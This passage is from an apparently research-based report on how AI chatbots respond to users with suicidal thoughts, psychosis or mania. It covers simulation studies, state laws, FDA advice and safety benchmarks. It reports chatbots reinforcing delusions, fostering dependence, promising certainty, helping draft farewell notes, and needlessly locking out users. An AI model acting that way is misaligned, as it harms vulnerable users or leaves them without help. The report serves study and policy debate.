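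The chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on. The rise was steepest for users with mania or psychosis and more gradual for those with depression. It was also earlier and sharper when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or have their distress glorified. The chatbots did more to enable self-harm when depressed users wanted their distress glorified. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the replies improved after becoming concerning.

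When chatbots harm users, Weilnhammer and colleagues think it is often because they give support that suits most people but worsens a particular user's problem. Agreement may comfort someone who has had a bad day but strengthen the delusional beliefs of someone with psychosis. Constant reassurance can make an insecure user more reliant on the chatbot.

Part of the increase came from the simulated users, who were trying to make the chatbot fail. The researchers went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and replaced the user message just before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much safer. The users may also have become harder to answer well, so the rising scores don't prove that a chatbot inevitably gets worse as a conversation goes on. Real people in distress can escalate too, but they aren't usually trying to make the chatbot fail.

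Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Sonnet's score should be treated with some caution because Sonnet also played the user and a related model did the scoring. When GPT-5 did both instead, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9.

To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the software's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The software was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors agreed only moderately on which replies were harmful. Only ten gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, the paper's first author and a psychiatrist, scored a third of the full conversations and agreed more closely with the software. Microsoft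 paid for the doctors' ratings and employs another of the authors, and its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

Another experiment tested an alternative to ending a conversation or letting it continue unchanged. In about 500 conversations, the researchers replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored an average of about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, where lower is better, than in an unedited copy of the same conversation. The improvement was small, but it lasted, and the user could keep talking. A company could use a classifier to trigger this kind of correction before the user sees the reply.

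### Drift in longer conversations

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to create 50 virtual patients and play them in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. In one condition, the patient followed a script that slowly increased the pressure. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness it exposed.

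One patient was a newly sober father who distrusted the health system and wanted Gemini to act as his private sponsor. Gemini eventually agreed to nightly check-ins and promised to keep them confidential. The researchers counted this as a boundary breach because the chatbot had accepted a professional role and made promises it should not have made.

| | Scripted pressure | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
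| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average exchange at which the first breach came | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Share of breaches that were promises of certainty | 56.5% | 48.5% |

About as many conversations failed under adaptive pressure as under scripted pressure, but they took about half as long to fail. Under scripted pressure, the share of conversations with a breach ranged from 78% for Grok 3 to 98% for DeepSeek-Chat. The most common breach was a promise such as "You will definitely be fine". Taking on a professional role and encouraging dependence were also common, while approval of self-harm was much rarer.

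The 88% therefore doesn't measure how many conversations were likely to hurt someone. Promising a person with panic disorder that all will be well can keep them seeking reassurance, but it is very different from encouraging suicide. GPT-5.2 also created the simulated patients, played them and judged the replies. Each test ended at the first breach, so Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the chatbot would have recovered.

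One experimental study recommends that when a chatbot detects a risk of self-harm, it should calm the user, change the subject and quickly offer human help, without continuing to chat or trying to persuade. The experiment didn't test this advice. Offering human help quickly is probably right, but some users in Tang and colleagues' interviews disliked chatbots that changed the subject, and a chatbot that stops asking questions cannot tell whether the danger is growing.

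The San Francisco nonprofit Transluce published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026 and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

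Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and the models connected users with human support more often than earlier ones. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A company that based its policy on the older models' failures may therefore be interrupting conversations its current model would handle safely.

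The remaining failures often began when a user asked for help with a practical task. Recent models would still help with fiction that appeared to be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appears in the same reply, so a chatbot may urge someone to seek support while writing the text they asked for. It would be better for the chatbot to refuse to write the text and keep talking to the user about why they wanted it.

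It is unclear how well tests of models predict the behaviour of the apps people use. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their nine models through developers' interfaces, without the apps' extra instructions and safeguards. Transluce compared the apps with models accessed this way and found that, apart from crisis banners, the apps were not generally safer. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, another audit, reports large differences between the two.

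### Harm that builds up over days

A conversation can also harm someone even if no single reply is unsafe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes people who use a chatbot compulsively, sleep less, withdraw from others and gradually narrow their attention to the chatbot. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot until three every morning. He is too tired to see his friends, so he feels lonelier the next night and talks for longer. Every reply might be kind and sensible, so a reviewer reading any one of them would find nothing wrong.

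According to Morrin, harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, far more than the ten or 20 in these simulations. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher, analyses more than a million words of Allan Brooks's chats with ChatGPT, which for nearly a month encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks's crisis involved delusions, not suicide, but it shows that harm can continue long after a 20-exchange test would have ended.

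The evidence that prolonged use causes this kind of harm is still weak. It comes mainly from clinicians' observations, reported cases and surveys that link heavier use with poorer mental health. 404 Media cites studies suggesting that users are more likely to show signs of a crisis as a session with some models gets longer. But people who are getting worse may also talk for longer, or turn to a chatbot because they already cannot sleep. To find out how much of the link is caused by chatbot use, researchers would need to follow people over time and preferably randomly assign them different amounts of use.

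Dependence is especially hard to judge because it can develop from something useful. Therabot's users said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. That trust may help somebody practise a difficult exercise or admit to suicidal thoughts, but it can also make confiding in the chatbot every night easier than confiding in a friend.

### Interrupting by time or pattern

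If harm builds up gradually, a rule triggered by the word "suicide" will often take effect too late, and it will miss users who never write the word. Companies could instead interrupt conversations after a certain amount of use, or when several warning signs appear together. The right remedy depends on whether the model's replies are getting worse or the person is sleeping less and becoming isolated.

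A company can deal with worsening replies without sending the user away. It can correct a reply, pass the conversation to another model, or give the model a short summary in place of the full history. In 2023, Microsoft took the blunter approach of temporarily limiting session length after its Bing chatbot produced disturbing material late in a conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose.

None of these measures makes a person stop chatting and go to bed. A time limit could do that better than a keyword rule. If users know the limit in advance, those who have just disclosed something painful have less reason to take the interruption as a rejection or to hide such thoughts next time. But time can also run out just as somebody finally mentions suicide. The application should then suspend the limit until it has asked about the danger and, if necessary, brought in a person. Some users may learn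 that mentioning suicide gets them more time, but that is a smaller problem than cutting off users who are actually suicidal.

Patterns of use are more informative than the time alone. An application might detect that someone has talked past two in the morning all week, doubled their hours of use and stopped mentioning friends. Any of these signs could be innocent, since the user may work nights or live in another time zone. The application should therefore respond mildly at first, for example by asking about sleep and suggesting that the user continue tomorrow.

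To recognise patterns across conversations, a system has to store sensitive information. It also has to act on what it finds. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A rule that counted flags over several weeks would have given OpenAI many chances to bring in a human reviewer. The same rule might flag a novelist who spends months on a book about suicide, so the reviewer should read some of the exchange before anyone interrupts it.

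Szoke and colleagues tested software that judges a whole conversation at once, using 100 transcripts written by clinicians. It identified every transcript in which the user showed signs of self-harm, including subtle ones, and 74% of those in which the AI therapist responded badly to thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms in either category. This is far better than the general filters that Kim and colleagues tested, but the transcripts were synthetic and each covered only one conversation. Signs that develop over several conversations, such as a month of lost sleep, would be harder for the software to recognise.

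### People under supervision, text without people

The results of the Therabot trial and the simulations seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. In the trial, people used an application built for therapy, and staff could correct its mistakes. In the simulations, software steered models, most of them general-purpose, towards failure, and nobody intervened. A chatbot could help most supervised patients and still fail badly with an unsupervised user who presses it for agreement.

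Trials are better evidence of benefit than simulations because they measure how people feel afterwards. They are weak evidence about rare harms and about products that run without staff. Simulations are better for finding dangerous replies and comparing models, because researchers can test each model with the same difficult simulated user. But they can't show what a real person does after the conversation, such as losing sleep, calling a friend or attempting suicide. The Ash audit used real conversations, but it measured only whether users received crisis resources, not what happened to them.

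A transcript also shows only part of a person's state. Morrin points out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, the researcher Jared Moore decided after an earlier study that simulations were not enough and began collecting real chat logs. Real logs can show how a conversation developed, but without a comparison group they can't show how the person would have fared if the chatbot had ended it.

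Simulations can favor chatbots that end conversations by default. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a chatbot that ended every conversation at the first message would look perfectly safe because it would never breach a boundary, and the test doesn't measure what the user does next. Reports of deaths after long conversations rarely include people who fared badly after a chatbot turned them away.

### The missing experiment

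No published trial has randomly assigned users at risk to either an interruption or continued conversation with a crisis referral. Morrin suggests supervised experiments to compare ways of ending or continuing a conversation. He cites research on psychotherapy, where people whose treatment ends early tend to have worse outcomes, and on crisis lines, where callers often improve while a counsellor supports them. These findings suggest that abrupt endings are risky, but they are not conclusive for chatbots, because people who leave therapy early may differ from those who stay, and a chatbot is not a trained counsellor.

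An experiment could recruit adults who agree in advance to take part, then study those who later show signs of remote risk. Everyone in the study would receive the same crisis referral. The chatbot would then end the conversation with half of them and keep talking to the rest, asking about danger and helping them contact someone. Anyone who said they intended to act soon would leave the experiment and get human help at once. Researchers would follow both groups for several months, recording suicidal thoughts, sleep, contact with other people, use of crisis services and suicide attempts.

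The number of participants depends mainly on how common the outcome is. For an outcome that affects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. The differences in the table are invented, but the starting point for crisis services is Koko's cautious figure of 16%. The first row uses the equivalent formula for an average score.

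| Outcome | Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicidal thoughts | 0.2 of a standard deviation | about 390 |
| Use of a crisis service | 16% against 20% | about 1,440 |
| Suicide attempts | 1% against 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Suicide attempts | 1% against 0.75% | about 21,800 |

A university would struggle to recruit participants for the studies in the last two rows. A large AI company could do it more easily because many of its users write about suicide every week. But many participants would not complete the follow-up. Only 41% of Koko's users answered its follow-up questions, so a trial with a similar response rate would have to recruit more than twice as many people as it needed answers from. Those who didn't answer might also be the ones who had fared worst. With participants' consent, researchers could reduce this problem by linking the results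 to health records, as Morrin proposes for studies of chatbot harm.

Suicidal thoughts and contact with other people are more practical main outcomes than deaths alone, which would take an even larger trial to measure, or satisfaction alone, which would favour the chatbot that feels kinder. The researchers would also need to count suicide attempts and stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse. Because everyone in imminent danger would leave the trial for human help, the results would apply only to people at less immediate risk.

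## What laws and regulators require

Between May 2025 and October 2026, American states passed laws on what chatbots must do when users mention suicide. These laws usually require a crisis referral. The California and New York laws don't require a chatbot to end the conversation at that point, although one of them may unintentionally have that effect.

### California's first law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits companies from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

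The law bans a company without a protocol from offering its chatbot to anyone. A company with a protocol must give suicidal users the referral, but the law does not require it to end the chat.

Other wording does discourage companies from letting chatbots discuss suicide. From July 2027, companies must report each year on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that would rule out both asking users whether they are thinking of killing themselves and making the referral, so legislators presumably meant replies that encourage suicide. The same section requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the best-known methods, such as the Columbia scale, consist of questions. A cautious company may still follow the literal reading. An earlier version of the bill would have discouraged such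 questions more, because it required companies to count how often a chatbot "brought up" suicidal ideation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The law defines a companion chatbot as any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. This definition depends on what a system can do, and it exempts only bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, along with some video game characters and voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, and the law's wording supports them. However, another California Legislature analysis contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions, which suggests that legislators had the companion products in mind.

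Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

### New York and other states

New York's AI companion law has been in force since November 5, 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services when they detect either. A missed case therefore doesn't automatically break the law. But a company with a less sensitive classifier would have to refer fewer users, and only the "reasonable efforts" requirement limits this.

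New York's definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's. It covers only systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California. An awkward side effect of the definition is that companies wanting to avoid coverage have a reason not to let their chatbots ask a distressed user, the next day, how they are feeling.

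The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. That comes to about $5.5 million a year, which could close a start-up but would have little effect on Google.

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, and both let individuals sue (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Washington also requires protocols for recognising eating disorders (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*).

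### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California passed a second law, named after Adam Raine, for users under 18. Most of its duties take effect on July 1, 2027. Unlike the earlier laws in California and New York, it treats imminent danger differently from other signs of risk.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that admits children must have a crisis protocol that includes a clear referral. If the company judges that a child's risk of suicide or self-harm is "credible and imminent", it must also take at least one of two further steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can connect the child directly to 988 or a similar line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents,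 but the statute lets them choose the direct connection instead.

That option is the closest thing to a warm handoff in any of these laws, and it is better than giving the child another telephone number. An earlier version would have required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours of signs of "substantial risk", according to a third California Legislature analysis. The enacted threshold will cause fewer false alarms and probably more missed cases. It also depends on the company determining that a threat is imminent, which software does poorly. If a company's software never identifies an imminent threat, the company only has to give the child a referral, unless an auditor or a court objects.

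By default, the law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the limits. The clause makes no exception for a crisis, though legislators could add one in a single sentence. As written, a teenager who first mentions suicide in the 59th minute could be locked out a minute later, unless the company doesn't count crisis support as chatting.

A chatbot may not, by default, carry a child's earlier conversations into new ones, but the ban doesn't cover information needed for the child's safety. Short notes about earlier warning signs, such as OpenAI's, therefore appear to be lawful.

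Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or from discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. The Raines allege that ChatGPT did the second, among other things. Claude Opus 5 wrote "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" to a simulated user who had declined a referral. That would be a risky reply to a 15-year-old in California.

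New York adopted its own law for minors on October 28, 2026. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, bans 12 categories of unsafe features and carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul said chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's mental health. If the law has no exception like California's, a chatbot might have to discard what a teenager wrote about suicide the week before. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

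### Bans on AI therapy

In 2025, Illinois and Nevada restricted who may offer therapy. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to provide it, and they may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Illinois's ban on detecting mental states is a strange rule for suicide prevention. Clinicians in the Sona study used a risk classifier to learn which clients needed a call. On a literal reading, the ban would prohibit an Illinois clinician from doing the same, because suicidal intent is a mental state. New York, by contrast, requires companies to attempt much the same kind of detection.

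The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Each violation can cost up to $15,000. This wording fits a purpose-built application far better than a general-purpose chatbot, even if both have the same conversation. Both states exempt self-help resources that do not claim to offer therapy, so a developer may be able to stay on the market by changing how it describes its product.

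Neither law requires a crisis referral. Someone in Nevada who loses access to a purpose-built application may open a general-purpose chatbot instead, and the state's law doesn't require those chatbots to have a crisis protocol. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The Therabot trial gives that objection some support, but only for an application whose staff monitored every message. Illinois also wanted to protect the jobs of its mental health workers, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), though that aim has no bearing on whether the software is safe.

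### What the state laws leave open

| Law | Trigger | Response required | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | User expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Crisis referral | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |
| New York, companion law | Company detects suicidal ideation or self-harm | Crisis referral | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, Adam's Law | Company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat | Parental alert or direct connection to a crisis line, as well as a referral | Suits by prosecutors and by children who suffer harm |
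| Illinois | Someone offers therapy without a licence, including through AI | None for a crisis | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Company offers AI programmed to provide mental health care | None for a crisis | Up to $15,000 per violation |

California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law do not define suicidal ideation. If companies follow the Columbia scale, a wish not to wake up counts, so the duty to refer begins at passive ideation. That threshold is reasonable because a referral does little harm to someone who doesn't need it. It is less clear whether a user who mentions an attempt from ten years ago has "expressed" suicidal ideation.

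The crisis provisions do not specify what a chatbot must do when a user declines the referral. A chatbot can comply whether it repeats the crisis line's number ten times or never mentions it again, and Nepal and colleagues found both patterns in September 2026. Both are to be expected when the law regulates only the initial referral, but without a similar test from before 2026, nobody can tell how much the law contributed.

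California's annual reports will give the number of referrals each company issued, but they won't separate out false alarms. A high number could mean that a company finds many people in danger or that it shows a banner to everyone who writes "this commute is killing me". Companies could let users mark a referral as mistaken, as Koko did. Some people in danger would do so too, but the state would at least have a rough count of false alarms alongside the total.

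### What the FDA's advisers wanted

Federal regulators have focused on products that claim to treat illness. On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), committee members thought the chatbot could widen access, shorten waiting times and supplement crisis services. They also feared it would miss or misread signs of harm, give unsafe advice and change its behaviour after updates.

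The committee wanted trials with few exclusions and a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and a gradual evaluation that began under clinicians' supervision. It also asked for "false-negative rates for safety events", meaning the share of those events that are missed.

The FDA then asked about three versions with fewer safeguards. One would be available over the counter to people who already had a diagnosis of depression. Another would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, and the third would do the same for several conditions. Members considered all three "significantly higher risk" than the prescription version. They thought current AI could not reliably detect suicidality or judge the severity of depression in people without a diagnosis, and said that any of these products would need ways to "stop use or escalate care" when it detected high risk or was uncertain.

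The argument for stopping use because of uncertainty is similar to the argument for stopping early. Some caution makes sense for a product with no clinician. But software that cannot judge severity will be uncertain about a large share of its users, and the summary does not specify whether they should be cut off or passed to a person.

The summary also includes no measure of false alarms to go with the false-negative rate. A chatbot that sent every user to an emergency department would have a false-negative rate of zero. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association came closest to raising this problem, saying that people often ignore frequent alerts on patient dashboards. Asking manufacturers for both error rates would add little work, since the same test produces both.

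The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee only advises the agency. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the meeting that it was "not focused on broadly available generative AI platforms" (FDA transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025), so the resulting advice doesn't cover the chatbots that most people confide in.

### Wellness product or medical device

Under guidance reissued in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to apply its device rules to general wellness products that make only wellness claims and pose a low risk to safety. A product can qualify if it claims to help with stress, but not if it claims to treat an anxiety disorder. The guidance is not binding and sets no threshold for a crisis response.

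Much therefore depends on how a company describes its software. When Torous asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medicine, Thomas Hull replied that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them and that they should use it alongside professional care. These disclosures are honest and useful, but they do not stop people in danger from using the app. In the random sample of Ash conversations, about one in 100 involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The requirement that a wellness product be low risk gives the FDA a better reason to examine an app's crisis response than the app's advertising does.

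In California, Adam's Law will soon require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The inquiry created no new duties. LaCasse describes the states as acting "in lieu of federal action".

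### The European Union and Britain

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two main cases. In the first, the system is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. In the second, the system's use appears on a list in Annex III, which does not include emotional support. The Act therefore does not class all mental-health chatbots as high-risk, although people often claim that it does.

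A chatbot whose maker intends it to treat depression is likely to be a medical device. EU device law puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or therapy in class IIa or above, which requires an outside assessment, so many purpose-built applications that claim to treat illness would be high-risk under the Act. A wellness application or a general-purpose chatbot usually would not be. Annex III of the Act also lists emotion recognition as high-risk, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, which excludes ordinary typed messages. The annex's entry on systems for triaging emergency patients might cover a chatbot that decides who gets urgent care.

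For everything else, the Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It also prohibits systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require a crisis referral.

In Britain, two regulators share responsibility. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides whether mental-health software is a medical device based on its intended purpose and how much it does. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which treats content that encourages or assists suicide as illegal. The act was written for search engines and for services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom has said that a chatbot that talks only to its own user and does not search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. Even then, the duties on illegal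 content would govern what a chatbot may write, but companies would still decide whether it should continue a conversation after a user mentions suicide.

### What liability rewards

A company deciding when to end a chat will consider its own legal costs as well as the user's interests. Suppose, with invented figures, that it expects to pay $10 million if a user dies after a conversation that continued, and nothing if the same user dies after a locked chat. Locking the chat costs it $10 in lost business. If p is the probability of a death for which it would have to pay, locking is cheaper when

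p × $10,000,000 > $10,

which is whenever p exceeds one in a million. The result holds even if locking the chat never saves anyone. In the earlier example, which weighed only users' interests, ending a chat was better than a referral and further conversation only above a 34% probability of imminent danger. The two probabilities measure different things, since people can be in imminent danger and survive, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

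The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to refer users elsewhere or end conversations. A missing referral is easy to prove, but a family whose relative died after a chatbot ended the conversation would have a short transcript and a difficult case. The Raine and Habib families both allege that ChatGPT failed to end conversations.

There is much clearer evidence that legal pressure has led chatbots to refer users to help than that it has led them to end conversations. By September 2026, SB 243 had been in force for eight months and OpenAI faced many lawsuits, yet ChatGPT's default model offered to keep talking in every reply after a simulated user declined help. However, Nepal and colleagues tested models without the apps' own filters, and Google's filter did stop Gemini from continuing earlier that year.

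At the FDA meeting, Andrew Trister of Verily said that those who deploy these systems usually carry the liability, because technology companies have nothing like malpractice insurance. He suggested pricing the risk as insurers do and protecting companies against some losses. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen worried instead that once the FDA has authorised an autonomous product, its maker may use the authorisation to defend itself against claims from people the product has harmed. Both concerns are reasonable. Any legal protection should depend on what the company does after the referral, because otherwise it would reward companies merely for giving a scripted referral.

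### Who bears the burden

The complaint that rules fall hardest on purpose-built applications holds for the therapy bans and the FDA's device rules, which apply to companies that say they offer treatment. It is less convincing for the companion laws. California's definition probably covers general-purpose chatbots, and Adam's Law requires their makers to pay for risk assessments, audits and age checks, though large companies can absorb those costs more easily. The American Innovators Network raised this objection to a companion bill on behalf of start-ups, according to the California State Assembly, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that the bill did too little for children.

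Supporters of regulation reply that companies have already had the chance to act voluntarily. In a press release from the California State Senate, Adam Raine's parents say that companies unleashed companion chatbots on children "with vastly inadequate protections". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, says technology companies have put profit ahead of children's safety for too long. OpenAI introduced its parental alerts in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued, which gives the supporters' argument some support. OpenAI itself backed Adam's Law, Lecher reports.

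This is a strong argument against leaving the matter to the companies. It doesn't show that any particular rule is good, and a company can meet California's basic requirement by giving users the same phone number that ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg.

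## Whether one standard could settle the threshold

A technical standard could cover the decisions that the laws leave to companies, such as what a chatbot should do after a user declines a referral, but experts have not agreed on one. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built applications from 11 countries and concluded that there is no agreed standard for how such software should identify a crisis.

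The applications handled danger very differently. Some gave users only a general instruction to seek help in an emergency. Clare R directed users to crisis services and blocked them from using the app again. Another switched from ChatGPT to prewritten replies whenever suicide came up. HopeBot answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. Only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined the term. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts, for whom the threshold matters most.

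Olisaeloka and colleagues find some common ground between guidance from the World Health Organization and the British government. Under both, a chatbot should detect signs of crisis, match its response to the risk, avoid encouraging dependence, and refer high-risk users to human or emergency support. But the developers of Clare R and of an application that continues the conversation could both claim to follow this guidance.

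### How the leading tests score a chatbot

VERA-MH is a test from Spring Health, which provides mental health care through employers. According to the paper *VERA-MH*, software simulates 100 users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and ten at no risk. Each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Another AI model then judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. The model answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with those about the most serious faults, so developers can see which fault lowered a rating.

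*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version that had only ten simulated users. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1, and the main AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. When two clinicians disagreed, however, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four AI judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category.

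All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same scoring guide. Their agreement shows that people can apply the guide consistently, but not that the guide is right. The consistency is still an achievement, because *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians' ratings were inconsistent under an earlier version.

VERA-MH penalizes a false alarm lightly, whatever the chatbot does next. In the version Bentley and colleagues checked, a chatbot gets a "suboptimal" rating for detection whether it needlessly recommends a helpline or needlessly ends the conversation, and the judge then skips the other four dimensions. Robotic replies and mixed messages about what the chatbot can discuss also count as suboptimal, which covers some refusals, but only when the user is at risk. Ending a conversation with an at-risk user brings a heavier penalty,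 because a chatbot that never asks directly about suicide or safety gets the worst rating on the dimension that covers those questions.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test from the University of Roehampton and Kivira Health, a British company. Software plays 200 users in conversations of up to 20 turns, and an AI judge scores each conversation on 47 items. In 160 of the cases, the user faces one or more of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Kivira Health paid for the engineering, and its chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, led the study with his wife, Laura Vowels, a psychologist at Roehampton. They have also studied Amanda, a mental-health chatbot whose conversations with real users were used as the benchmark for the simulated ones.

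The researchers tested 125 configurations of 33 models. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for recognising and interpreting risk but 79.9 for exploring it, so the chatbots mostly noticed the danger but asked too little about it. The judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy because Vowels and colleagues did not correct it for chance, and on items that nearly every chatbot passes, a judge that passed every chatbot would also match the consensus. For the severity of suicide risk, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time.

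K-Bench's risk score contains no penalty for false alarms. When a conversation contains no risk of a given kind, the judge skips the risk items for that kind. A chatbot may still lose marks for a needless referral, refusal or termination on other items, which cover autonomy and whether guidance towards support is proportionate. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because the developers keep the full wording private. The judge also skips items that a conversation never reached, so that a chatbot does not lose marks for running out of turns. Unless the private instructions deal with it separately, a chatbot that ended the conversation itself could avoid losing marks in the same way.

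K-Bench's choice of cases is another problem. It tests remote risk least, although that is where people disagree most about how a chatbot should respond. Of its 160 risk cases, 89 are imminent and only 15 are low in severity.

MindBench.ai has more independent backing. Torous's team developed it with the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), an American advocacy group for people with mental illness and their families. NAMI quoted Torous in its announcement as wanting an "independent, evidence-informed resource". MindBench.ai assesses a product's crisis protocols, privacy, clinical reasoning, conversational style and openness about its limits. It builds on the team's earlier reviews of more than 500 mental-health apps.

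MindBench.ai is more like a consumer guide than a pass-or-fail standard, and NAMI (2025) says it is not creating a seal of approval. For crises, NAMI plans to check whether a tool recognises distress and offers "appropriate, safe next steps". A reviewer could mark down a needless referral, refusal or termination as inappropriate, but the quoted wording does not specify a penalty for any of them.

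### A perfect score for locking every chat

An invented example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose 1,000 people mention death to a chatbot. Of these, 100 have suicidal thoughts, and the other 900 are grieving, writing fiction or doing homework. One chatbot locks every chat that mentions death. Another keeps every chat open and asks what the person means and, if it seems warranted, whether they are thinking of suicide. It then gives a crisis referral to 95 of the 100 people at risk and to 45 of the other 900.

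| | Locks every chat | Asks, then responds |
|---|---|---|
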